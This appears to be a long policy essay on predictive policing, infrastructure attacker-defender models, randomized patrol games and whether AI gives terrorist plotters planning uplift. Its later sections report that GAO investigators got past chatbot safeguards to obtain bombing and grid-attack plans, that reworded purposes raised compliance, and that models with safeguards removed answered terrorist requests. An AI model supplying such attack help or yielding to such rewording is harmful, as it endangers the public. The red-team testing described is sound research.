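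CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, a US Justice Department assessment, concludes that the experiment did not have its intended effects. It also says that violent crime rose by a statistically significant amount in the districts where officers were only told about the forecast. The paper on the experiment reports 56 percent more violent crime in those districts, but says the difference was not statistically significant. It puts little weight on any of the violent-crime results because the counts were so low.

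Chicago's list did not make the people on it any less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell after the police introduced the list, but they had already been falling. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, though only nine of them were. Saunders and colleagues report the department's explanation that detectives looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Using a model built to find likely victims as a source of suspects may have helped solve some cases, but civil-liberties groups warn about this kind of change in use.

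### When patrols create the data

Police find some crimes only because they are looking. A model trained on records of those crimes may send officers back to the same places whether or not crime is worse there. Kristian Lum and William Isaac illustrated this problem in 2016 by running PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Danielle Ensign and colleagues later showed mathematically how this feedback loop can keep reinforcing itself.

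Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of drug dealing, but past patrols have left 60 recorded offenses in A and 40 in B. The police have ten patrols, each of which finds ten offenses a month in either district. The software sends all ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime.

| | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After one month | 160 | 40 | 80% |
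| After two months | 260 | 40 | 87% |

The records seem to confirm the forecast more strongly every month, although the districts are identical. Sending six patrols to A and four to B would stop the gap from widening but keep the 60–40 split forever.

Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop. If residents of each district also report 100 offenses a month, A's share levels off at about two-thirds. That is still wrong, but the police continue to learn of offenses in B. The problem is therefore worse for drug offenses, which few people report, than for burglary and car theft, the crimes in the Los Angeles trial. An agency can correct for it by counting offenses found per patrol instead of total offenses, as long as it sends some patrols to every district.

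Completed mass-casualty attacks are recorded whether or not police were nearby, so forecasts based on them largely avoid this feedback loop. Forecasts based on foiled plots, terrorism arrests or reports of suspicious behavior are much more exposed to it, because investigators find more of these in the communities they watch most closely. Attacks are so rare that an agency may be tempted to train its model on this more plentiful data.

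### Programs since the trials

Many American police departments have lost interest in the products these studies tested. Chicago stopped using its list in 2019, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief*, a summary of the Philadelphia experiment for police leaders, says predictive policing was "all the rage" a few years earlier, when sessions on it drew crowds at annual police conferences.

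Britain, by contrast, has been moving toward crime prediction. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official records could help identify people likely to commit murder. The ministry said the project was for research only. In August 2025 the government announced plans for an AI-assisted map that would forecast where crime was likely in England and Wales and be running by 2030.

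Like Chicago's list, the homicide research is limited because murder is rare even among people at high risk. It also comes close to the kind of profiling banned by the European Union, although the ban doesn't apply in Britain. The map has better prospects, because predictions about places have done better in trials. To show that the map is worth having, the police would need to compare it with an ordinary map of recent crimes while keeping the number of patrols constant. Shreveport tried this comparison but couldn't keep the policing the same.

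Newer software may well predict better than the programs in these trials, which all predate today's language models. Better predictions alone would not fix the problem in Shreveport and Chicago, where police had forecasts but no agreed plan for using them.

### What carries over to rare attacks

Failure to act on predictions is probably a problem in counterterrorism too, as the suicide-hijacking scenario that officials set aside before September 11 suggests. Someone with the authority and staff to respond would still have to act on a model's warning. Counterterrorism agencies may take a warning of mass murder more seriously than police take a warning of car theft, but they would also see many more false alarms for each real attack.

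The Los Angeles algorithm relied on crimes clustering in the same map squares. Like the terrorism forecasts, it could therefore predict attacks only in places where they are frequent.

Proving that a system prevents attacks would be far harder than proving that it prevents burglaries. *Was the pope to blame?*, a follow-up to the Philadelphia trial, finds that even a large city with a lot of property crime may have too little of it in such small areas for a trial to detect a useful effect. If a program that halved the number of attacks were tested in half of a country, the other half would need to suffer nearly 50 attacks during the trial to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the whole country had two major attacks every three years, that would take about 150 years.

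None of the five studies reports that offenders used the forecasts to avoid police, though none was designed to test this. The nearest case is in Philadelphia, where officers suspected that residents had learned to recognize the unmarked cars. Residents would have learned this by watching the street, not by seeing the software's map. Offenders do respond to police they can see. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite interviews in which researchers asked more than 130 offenders to imagine two police cars passing in a short time. Of these, 63 percent said they would commit the crime at another time or place, and 23 percent said they would give up for the day.

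Los Angeles officers received the forecasts as printed maps at roll call and could easily have lost them. Most of the squares stayed the same for weeks, so an old map would have remained fairly accurate. A burglar would have gained little from one, since officers spent an average of only 31 minutes a day in each square. Someone planning a mass-casualty attack might value the map more, because a single encounter with an officer could end the plot. But the map would show only where police had been told to go, and in Plainfield they seldom went there.

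## Does a defender's model contain an attacker's plan?

The crime forecasts that police tried in Los Angeles and Philadelphia estimated where offenses would happen next, but not how an offender would respond to a patrol. Vulnerability maps and attack simulations often do model how an attacker would respond to defenses. To decide what to protect, a defender uses the software to calculate an intelligent attacker's best target, then repeats the calculation with that target protected. The software therefore contains part of an attacker's plan, the choice of target. Whether someone who stole the software could use that information depends largely on whether the defender has already protected those targets.

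### From a ranking to a best attack

The simplest vulnerability map scores one site at a time. An analyst removes a site from a computer model of the network, measures how much worse the rest performs, puts the site back and moves on to the next. Allowing for protection gives a score such as:

score = harm if the site is lost × chance that an attack on it would succeed

If a site has a potential loss of 10 units but its guards would stop nine attacks in ten, it scores 1. An unguarded site with a potential loss of 4 units scores 4, so it ranks higher.

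A ranking like this can miss the worst attacks. Suppose two power lines feed a town and either could carry the whole load. Removing one does no harm, so each line scores zero, but losing both would black out the town. Sean Gorman's map of American infrastructure revealed similar hidden dependencies.

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, looked for the worst combination of losses instead. The four researchers, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, nested three decisions inside one another:

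1. The operator runs whatever still works as cheaply as possible, counting unmet demand as a cost.
2. The attacker, who can disable only a limited number of parts, picks the ones that make this lowest cost as high as possible.
3. The defender, who can protect only a limited number of parts, picks the ones that make the attacker's best result as small as possible.

Written as a formula, the defender is looking for:

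min over defenses ( max over attacks ( min over ways of running the system ( cost ) ) )

This calculation represents an attack as a 1 or a 0 for each part of the network, where a 1 means the part stops working. The model doesn't represent how anyone reached the part, what they used or who might have stopped them, so the solution lists parts to disable but gives no method for disabling them.

Brown and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical 69-line power grid that engineers use for testing. They let the attacker cut four lines and the defender protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. The best defense covered only two of the four lines in that attack, yet it reduced the worst possible cost to $421,028 an hour. The attacker's best choice was then four other lines, even though two of the original four were still unprotected. When the researchers made the model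 protect all four original lines first, as a sensible planner might, the worst cost was $538,192 an hour, 28 percent more than with the best defense.

The first attack list would have been valuable to a thief only until the defender put the protection in place. After that, an attack using it could cost the defender at most $421,028 an hour. The second list, the best attack on the defended grid, would stay useful for longer because it shows what the defender lacked the resources to protect. A thief who also took the software could recalculate the list whenever the defenses changed, although in 2006 the researchers could not yet solve the three-level problem for a full-size grid.

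The method assumes that the attacker has a perfect model of the network. Brown and colleagues call this assumption "strong but prudent", since an attacker who knows less can only do less damage. A defender who plans this way has already allowed for a leak. But most real attackers probably know less than the method assumes, so the defender is somewhat safer than calculated, and a leak could remove that extra safety.

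### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Unlike walls and spare power lines, patrols can move, and defenders can use security games to decide how. In these games, the attacker knows the defender's policy and picks the best target.

*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes a program that airport police in Los Angeles began using in August 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints, and three months later to assign dog patrols to terminals. The program needs a payoff for each side for every combination of checkpoint and attack, based partly on the damage an attack would do and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker. It also needs a list of possible types of attacker, with different abilities and aims, and the probability of facing each. From these it calculates how often to use each arrangement of checkpoints, then draws a schedule at random. Officers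 can override the schedule, and the program warns them if their changes make it much worse.

Checkpoints scheduled this way had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009, according to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010). That figure shows that the police used the program, but not whether it deterred anyone. The case for the program rests mainly on theory and on the weakness of the alternatives. People who try to invent random schedules easily fall into patterns, which an attacker can learn by watching.

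A defender's model can reasonably assume that the attacker knows the policy, because letting an opponent see a commitment can be an advantage. Pita and colleagues give an example in which one player gets a payoff of 2 if both sides choose at the same time. If that player first commits to choosing between two actions with equal probability, the other side's best response changes and the player's payoff rises to 3.5.

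### A worked example

Suppose an attacker can choose among three targets, A, B and C, which are worth 10, 6 and 4 to them. The police have one patrol a day, and it fully protects the target it visits. If the patrol visits a target with probability p, then:

attacker's expected yield = value × (1 − p)

The table compares four patrol policies.

| Patrol policy | Yield at A | Yield at B | Yield at C | Attacker's best |
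|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Equal chance for each target | 6.67 | 4 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to value | 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Best random policy | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

Giving every target an equal chance is worse than always guarding A, because the patrol spends two-thirds of its days at less valuable targets. Weighting the patrol by value works better, but an attacker who learns the weights will still choose A. The best policy makes all three targets equally attractive. If a, b and c are the probabilities of visiting A, B and C, then:

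10(1 − a) = 6(1 − b) = 4(1 − c), with a + b + c = 1

The solution is a ≈ 0.61, b ≈ 0.35 and c ≈ 0.03. Any other policy would leave at least one target yielding more than 3.87, because extra patrol days at one target have to come from another.

The police could publish these probabilities without helping the attacker, who would expect 3.87 wherever they struck. The next table shows the value of different kinds of knowledge.

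| What the attacker knows | Yield with no patrol | Yield with the best random patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they pick at random | 6.67 | 3.87 |
| The ranking of targets | 10 | 3.87 |
| The ranking and the patrol probabilities | Does not apply | 3.87 |
| The ranking and today's roster | Does not apply | 7.55 |

An attacker who has the roster gets nearly twice the yield. On the 61 percent of days when the patrol is at A, they attack B and get 6. On the other days they attack A and get 10. With a second patrol, an attacker would get 1.94 without the roster and 5.81 with it, three times as much. The roster would then be slightly more valuable to steal, adding 3.87 to the attacker's yield instead of 3.68.

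Leaks therefore matter most when they reveal a current schedule or an unprotected weakness. A leaked schedule is useful for only a day if the police draw a new one daily, but an unprotected weakness may last for years.

Anyone who knew all three patrol probabilities, and knew that the police were using the best policy, could also work out that the values of targets A, B and C are in the ratio 10 to 6 to 4. That wouldn't help an attacker while the patrols continued, but if the police cut them to save money, the attacker could use the old probabilities to choose a target. A program like the one in Los Angeles also has to store its payoffs, which amount to a vulnerability map.

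### Hidden defenses

A defender can also keep the defenses themselves secret, which may make them much more effective while the secret lasts. Brown and colleagues modeled someone trying to cross a border undetected. The probability of detection was 0.04 with no new security and 0.11 when the defender added checkpoints, patrols and sensors that the person could see and avoid. Placing two surprise roadblocks and a hidden set of sensors on the person's expected route raised it to 0.6.

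The comparison is only a rough guide to how much secrecy helps, because the two defenses used different equipment and the researchers put little trust in the absolute numbers. The researchers also expected people to learn about the roadblocks eventually, and anyone who did could take another route. A leak would destroy most of the benefit of a hidden defense, whereas the best random patrol doesn't depend on keeping its probabilities secret.

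Many defenses combine disclosure with secrecy. An agency might announce that it patrols at random, which could deter some attackers, but share each day's roster only with the officers who need it.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Publishing the patrol probabilities is harmless in the example only because the police know exactly what each target is worth to the attacker. Suppose B is really worth 9, perhaps because it has symbolic importance that the police overlooked. With the same patrols, B now yields about 5.8, while A still yields 3.87. An attacker who doesn't know the probabilities might go for A, the more valuable target, but one who has seen them would choose B. A leaked policy can therefore help attackers whose aims the defender has misjudged. Including several types of attacker, as the airport program does, reduces this problem if the police have thought of the right types.

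The list of targets can also be incomplete. Suppose the police overlooked a fourth target, D, worth 5. Because D gets no patrol, an attacker who notices it will do better there than anywhere else. If the police had included D, the best policy would have limited the attacker to about 4.29. That policy would never send the patrol to C, which is worth only 4 even when unguarded. An attacker who assumed that every unpatrolled target was a mistake could therefore choose a worse target. In mass-casualty attacks, though, any crowd is a possible target, and nobody can list every crowd in advance.

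Security games also assume that the attacker chooses rationally. This hardly matters in the example, since every target yields the same payoff. It matters more when the two sides value outcomes differently, as they can in the airport program, because an attacker who picks a poor target by their own standards might do the defender more harm than their best choice would.

Jain and colleagues also assume that an attacker who finds several targets equally good will choose the one that suits the defender best. The usual justification is that the defender could make that target slightly more attractive by adjusting the patrols a little. This holds in theory, but a real attacker who has watched a few weeks of patrols is unlikely to notice so small a difference.

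### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A dispute over an American risk assessment raised the question of whether to model attackers' choices at all. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security used a computer model to assess the risk from deliberate releases of 28 biological agents, in order to guide national spending on defenses. The model used an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability at each branch. Engineers developed this method for accidents such as reactor failures. Experts estimated the probabilities, including those for the attackers' decisions.

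A National Research Council committee, separate from the one that studied data mining, reviewed the assessment in 2008. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of that review, the Council objected that the model treated deliberate decisions as random events, unrelated to how much harm they would do. A terrorist, unlike a storm, may well respond to a town's defenses by choosing another target. The Council wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

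Assuming that attack probabilities stay fixed can overstate the return on defensive spending. Suppose experts think there is a 70 percent chance that attackers will choose target A, where they would do 10 units of harm, and a 30 percent chance that they will choose target B, where they would do 6. The expected harm is 8.8 units. If the government fully protects A and the probabilities stay fixed, the expected harm falls to 1.8, but attackers who see the protection and switch to B will do 6 units of harm.

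DHS disputed much of this in a reply to a draft of the review. DHS (2008) argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had taken terrorists' aims into account, and that leading specialists disagreed about which method was best. A simpler analysis that the department ran alongside the main one had matched 75 to 80 percent of its priorities. DHS admitted one mathematical mistake but said it had not affected the results.

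The committee preferred two alternatives, a decision tree in which terrorists choose the most harmful option at each step and a three-level model by Brown, Carlyle and Wood. Both assume that attackers know which choices will do the most harm. DHS's strongest argument was that this is unrealistic, because even the American government, after a decade of work on such models, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. Terrorists would have nothing comparable, DHS argued, so they would act on "perceived consequences", the harm they expected to do. The committee had some stake in the dispute too, since its chairman had presented the decision tree at conferences and Brown was a member.

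The committee had the better case on how to decide what to protect. Analysts can allow for an attacker's intelligence when they estimate a probability, but they would have to redo the estimate for every defense the government might buy. DHS, however, was more realistic about what attackers know.

If, as the department argues, terrorists choose badly because they lack good models of the consequences, a stolen model could correct their mistakes. In the three-target example with no patrol, an attacker who wrongly believes that B is the most valuable target attacks it and gets 6. If they knew the true values, they would attack A and get 10. The planning uplift is the difference between what an attacker gets by choosing on the true values and what they get by choosing on their own beliefs, so it is largest for attackers whose beliefs are furthest from the truth.

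However, a stolen model is only as useful to a thief as it is accurate. The National Research Council found that the assessment's disease models were more detailed than the available data could support, and described the precision of one as "illusory". Such a model could mislead an attacker as easily as a government. A power grid model is less likely to mislead, because engineers can measure how much each line carries and check the model's predictions against everyday operation.

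### Why software is different

A simulated cyberattack is much closer to a real cyberattack than a simulated attack on a building or power line is to a real physical attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds practice networks to measure how well AI models can break into computer systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest of these networks so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an older one failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newest model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

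The practice network runs real software, so the models had to carry out a real attack to succeed. The same actions could work against any organization with the same weaknesses. In this respect, a record of a successful run is more like a working tool than a list of targets.

The test conditions limit how far the result extends to real networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than it intended. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and the network was small and unlike those of most organizations (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A record of one run might be useless against a differently built network. The models' ability to find a way in carries over more readily, because they had to discover one that nobody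 had left for them.

Running Brown and colleagues' program on a power grid produces a list of lines, not a plan that anyone can carry out. An attacker with the list would still need people, materials and skill, and would have to avoid detection. Many plots fail at these stages, and the list helps with them only if it includes places that are easy to reach.

A written attack scenario could contain more of a plan than a list does. A language model asked for a realistic scenario might describe how the attackers prepared, timed the attack and responded to setbacks, because these details make an exercise more convincing. Exercise planners often don't need them. A hospital practicing for mass casualties needs to know how many patients will arrive, how quickly and with what injuries, but not how the attackers prepared.

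## Would attackers learn anything they could not learn elsewhere?

A list of critical power lines or a written attack scenario gives planning uplift only if the attacker could not have produced something as good without it. American agencies faced this problem long before chatbots. After September 11 they took many maps and aerial images off their websites for fear that terrorists would use them, and then had to decide what the public could have back. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey asked RAND for a way to choose. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *Mapping the Risks*, proposed three tests:

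1. Usefulness: would the information help someone choose a target, or plan an attack on it?
2. Uniqueness: could that person get it elsewhere, for instance from another map or by going to look?
3. Benefits and costs: would restricting it improve security enough to justify the loss to everyone else who uses it?

### What RAND found in public maps

RAND researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. Their summary, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), reports that fewer than 6 percent (at most 37 datasets) looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent (at most six) looked both useful and unique, and agencies had stopped publishing those after September 11. The researchers found no dataset that an attacker would have needed to carry out an attack.

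These low figures are more reassuring because the researchers deliberately looked where sensitive material was most likely to be. But almost nothing could meet their definition of critical, because an attacker with many possible targets and methods can do without any one dataset. Information that isn't critical can still give planning uplift by making a plan better.

The uniqueness test comes closer to measuring uplift because it accounts for what attackers could find elsewhere. RAND also examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and state agencies, and found that many had the same information or better. Withdrawing a federal map when equivalent information is available elsewhere does little to stop an attacker, but it hurts people who depend on the map, such as fishing crews who need accurate nautical charts and emergency planners.

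Baker and colleagues found that public information was much more useful for choosing a target than for planning an attack on it. Planning takes detailed, current knowledge of a site's internal layout, weaknesses and security practices, which owners don't normally publish. The researchers expected attackers to fill these gaps by watching the site, reading textbooks and trade journals, or talking to people who knew that type of facility.

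That is reassuring about public maps but worrying for some threat-anticipation systems. A vulnerability map that draws on confidential inspection reports contains much of the information that RAND thought attackers lacked. An agency applying RAND's tests could reasonably publish most of its ordinary maps and keep the vulnerability map secret.

### Combining public facts quickly

RAND's percentages count datasets individually, so they don't show what someone could learn by combining them. Sean Gorman's map of American infrastructure had already revealed weaknesses that no single source showed. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of datasets:

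pairs among n datasets = n(n − 1) ÷ 2 = 629 × 628 ÷ 2 = 197,506

There are more than 41 million possible combinations of three. Nearly all of them would be useless to an attacker, and a person looking for the useful ones by hand could check only a tiny fraction. With AI, this kind of search takes much less work.

In November 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified about risks to the Defense Department. It warned that the traces people leave online can add up to a profile that reveals sensitive or even classified information.

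*Artificial Intelligence*, which GAO released a year later in November 2026, describes a test of how well AI could assemble an attack plan. Investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of that year. Two of the platforms produced information for bombings intended to cause mass casualties, and two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them. GAO concluded that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms had turned it into viable plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

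Every fact in those plans would fail RAND's uniqueness test, yet a plotter who gets a workable plan in a day has gained something. The test therefore has to cover the finished plan and the time and skill needed to make it, as well as the facts it contains. Saving a few weeks matters less to a patient plotter than to one who might otherwise give up, but it also shortens the period when friends, relatives or the police might notice the preparations.

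GAO's investigators verified the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. A plotter would find this harder, because they can't easily ask an expert whether an attack would work, and watching a site risks attracting attention. GAO was also testing whether the platforms would provide such information, and its comparison with "weeks or months" appears to be an estimate, not a measurement of how long people take without AI.

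### Pranks as a stand-in for attacks

An experiment can test this directly by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. Researchers can't ask volunteers to plan a mass-casualty attack, so a group at the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) asked them to plan pranks. NCITE is a DHS-funded academic center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha whose researchers study "malevolent creativity", the invention of new ways to cause deliberate harm.

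In *AI Made Me Do It*, Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues recruited 180 people online, told them that a fictional rival team posed a social threat, and asked them to come up with a prank against it. Each person had five minutes to gather information before describing the prank in detail. 64 people used a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, 47 typed questions to an animated avatar that answered aloud, and 69 had only a digital notebook.

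The researchers expected AI to make the pranks more original, better and more harmful, but the people without AI had the most harmful ideas. They concluded that publicly available AI had "prevented harmful ideation". The chatbot may have refused nasty requests or steered people toward milder ones. People using AI may also have had less time to think about the rival team than people with a notebook, because they spent some of their five minutes typing questions and reading answers.

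The effect also depended on how people used the chatbot. Those who used it to gather information had more original ideas, and those who asked it to evaluate their ideas had more harmful ones. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups, because participants seem to have chosen how to use the chatbot. People who already wanted a crueler prank may have been more likely to ask it to evaluate their ideas.

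Later NCITE studies support the idea that safeguards were responsible. In *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, Hunter and Elson (2025) compared language models with and without ethical constraints. The constrained tool suppressed harmful ideas, and they concluded that AI's effect on such ideas depends on how tightly guidelines constrain it. A red team can't simulate attacks with software that blocks discussion of them. Results from an ordinary chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a defender's version.

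A planned experiment could separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the task. NCITE's *How can terrorists use AI, the metaverse, and video games* describes a design with four groups, in which people do either a malevolent or a neutral task with either a censored or an uncensored AI. If H is the average harmfulness of a group's ideas, the main quantity of interest is:

interaction = (H uncensored − H censored, malevolent task) − (H uncensored − H censored, neutral task)

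Suppose removing the safeguards raises the average from 3 to 5 on the malevolent task but leaves it at 2 on the neutral one. The interaction would be 2, which would suggest that uncensored AI helps people who are trying to cause harm without making other people's ideas more harmful. If the average rose by 2 on both tasks, the interaction would be zero, and the AI would be making ideas more harmful even when people hadn't asked for harmful ones.

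Hunter and Elson (2025), in *Malevolent Creativity*, also planned to study AI agents, which can act on their own, and robots. They expected access to these tools to increase harmful ideas among people who identify strongly with a group and feel that harm is justified. They may well be right, but their earlier prediction about chatbots and harm was wrong.

### What a prank can show about terrorism

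Pranks are a reasonable way to study whether a tool pushes people's ideas toward harm. The experiment is safe and cheap, researchers can repeat it with new models, and it includes a comparison group without AI, which GAO's test seems to have lacked. Participants also respond to a threat from a rival group, and many extremists see their own violence as that kind of response.

People who answer an online survey have little reason to keep trying when a chatbot refuses, while a plotter may have months to rephrase the request, switch to another model or look elsewhere. A safeguard that stops survey respondents for five minutes might therefore do little to stop a determined attacker.

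The prank studies also don't measure whether AI helps people plan. A more harmful idea is not necessarily a better plan, since the most harmful prank on the list may be impossible to carry out. *Harnessing Harm* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same team, discusses how AI could affect each stage of harmful creativity, from defining a problem to planning how to carry out an idea. Many terrorist plots fail when the plotters try to get materials, avoid being caught or recover from a mistake. The prank experiment couldn't show whether AI would have helped with any of these, because it stopped when participants had described their idea.

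### A public guide to imagining attacks

In August 2025, NCITE researchers published a guide that directly raises the problem of inversion risk. *Opportunities for using generative AI for malevolent creativity information gathering* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2025) advises homeland security staff on how to use AI to generate ideas for attacks. The researchers argue that defenders can prepare for new threats by going through the same creative process as terrorists, with the same tools. They promise "controlled, ethical" prompts, but anyone can find the guide on the university's website.

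RAND's tests are useful for thinking about this decision. Advice on getting attack ideas from AI could plainly be useful to an attacker, but it is less likely to be unique. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that two researchers at Moonshot, which works against online threats, have seen extremists on messaging channels exchanging prompts and links to chatbot conversations. An attacker would gain from the NCITE guide only if it worked better than the advice already circulating.

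Open publication helps because the staff who might need the guide work for thousands of state, local and private organizations, and many of them cannot access restricted federal documents. It probably adds little risk, but limiting the most practical parts to people who can show that they work in security would probably sacrifice little of that benefit. NCITE could still publish its reasoning and results openly.

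### Plotters who have used chatbots

Researchers now count cases in which real plotters used AI. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in October 2026, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online, counts more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence worldwide in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". It links these cases to more than 70 deaths.

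*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes how the plotters used AI to learn about weapons and how to avoid detection, make images of the attack they had in mind, and refine their tactics in conversation. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Other uses had little to do with planning. According to DW, a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Finland in May 2025 had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto.

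None of these counts measures how much AI helped. The death counts cover attacks where AI played some part, and many of the victims might have died without it. To measure the benefit, a researcher would have to know how the same plotter would have done with a search engine instead. Plotters' use of chatbots would also rise along with everyone else's, even if the advice were worthless. If 40 percent of young adults ask chatbots for practical advice and plotters resemble their peers, about 40 percent of young plotters will too.

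The counts could be too low, because someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with a technology company. They could also have risen partly because investigators now look for chatbot conversations on suspects' devices.

The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said both main factions used AI for help with weapons, tactical planning, staying hidden and reviewing missions afterward. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group began using AI years ago.

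This is some evidence against the view that established groups stick to familiar methods, though such groups do tend to adopt cheap, simple products, and a free chatbot is one. The skeptics' argument that written instructions can't replace practical experience may also apply less here, because Boko Haram already had the experience, and a chatbot that answers follow-up questions can help experienced people solve a problem in a way that a manual can't.

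The interviews are still better evidence that groups use AI than that they benefit from it. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and they can't easily tell whether a mission succeeded because of the AI. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Juelich acknowledges the study's limitations and says that AI may give groups uplift today only in planning attacks and troubleshooting. That claim is narrow, but it includes planning, which matters most here.

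Specialists disagree about how much this helps attackers. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI might give attackers more information faster but was unlikely to make their attacks more successful. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, conceded that a determined person would eventually find most of the information elsewhere, but he worried more about speed and about the conversation itself, which can work like coaching. Dass noted that lone attackers used to get such support from people in conflict zones who contacted them on social media. A chatbot may add little for an attacker who has a helper like that, but it could add a good deal for one who doesn't.

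### Testing what the models will say

Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts, based on real terrorist use cases, to 27 leading models and judged whether each answer went beyond what a web search would easily find. About a third did, and DW gives the share of usable answers as 32 percent. The models fully refused 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. If no full refusal contained anything usable, about three-quarters of the other answers did.

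Two of the 27 models were versions whose safeguards somebody had removed. They complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, which raised the average. Suppose every model received the same number of prompts and every compliant answer from those two was usable. The average for the other 25 would then be:

(27 × 32% − 89% − 100%) ÷ 25 ≈ 27%

That is still more than one answer in four. The safeguards also depended on how a request was worded. Changing only its stated purpose raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent.

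Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum. Each prompt was a question in English with no follow-up, and the test covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organization's list. A persistent user would probably get more. But some attackers have better alternatives than a web search, as an organized group with its own bomb-makers clearly does. The test also graded the answers rather than plans people made with them. The organization has some stake in the result too, because it is offering to help developers build its list of misuses into their safety tests.

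The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of ten chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, and eight of the chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. Some of the advice concerned "locations to target". Such advice would be no more useful than a street map if it only gave directions to a well-known building, but a reasoned comparison of several sites would begin to resemble a vulnerability map.

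Tech Against Terrorism released a larger test in October 2026, covering more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This is a strict standard. Suppose 200 of the requests concern such subjects and a model independently has a 0.5 percent chance of answering each one fully:

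P(at least one full answer) = 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

A model that refused 199 times in 200 would therefore fail more often than not. A strict standard makes sense because an attacker may need only one complete answer, but the failure rate doesn't mean that three in five models usually help.

It is also unclear how many of the failing models were in their original form. Anadolu Agency's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a Turkish article based on the CBS report, says that the three in five failed after their safeguards were removed. One model's score fell from 97 to about 3. If Anadolu is right, the figure is mainly evidence of how fragile safeguards are on models that anyone can download and modify, and much weaker evidence about the commercial chatbots most people use.

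### What a specialized system would still add

As general models improve, a defender's system that holds confidential data keeps more of its value to an attacker than one built only on public data. Suppose a plan scores 55 out of 100 when made with a system built on public data, and 80 when the system also holds confidential data. The table uses invented scores to show the uplift from each system as the public alternative improves.

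| Attacker's best alternative | Score of that plan | Uplift from the public-data system | Uplift from the confidential-data system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| A chatbot | 50 | 5 | 30 |
| A better chatbot | 55 | 0 | 25 |

An attacker with the better chatbot has no reason to steal the public-data system. The confidential data still adds 25 points, because an attacker cannot learn which alarm is broken or how many guards work at night from a public model, however much it improves. The model's output might include a guess at these details, but the attacker would have to check it.

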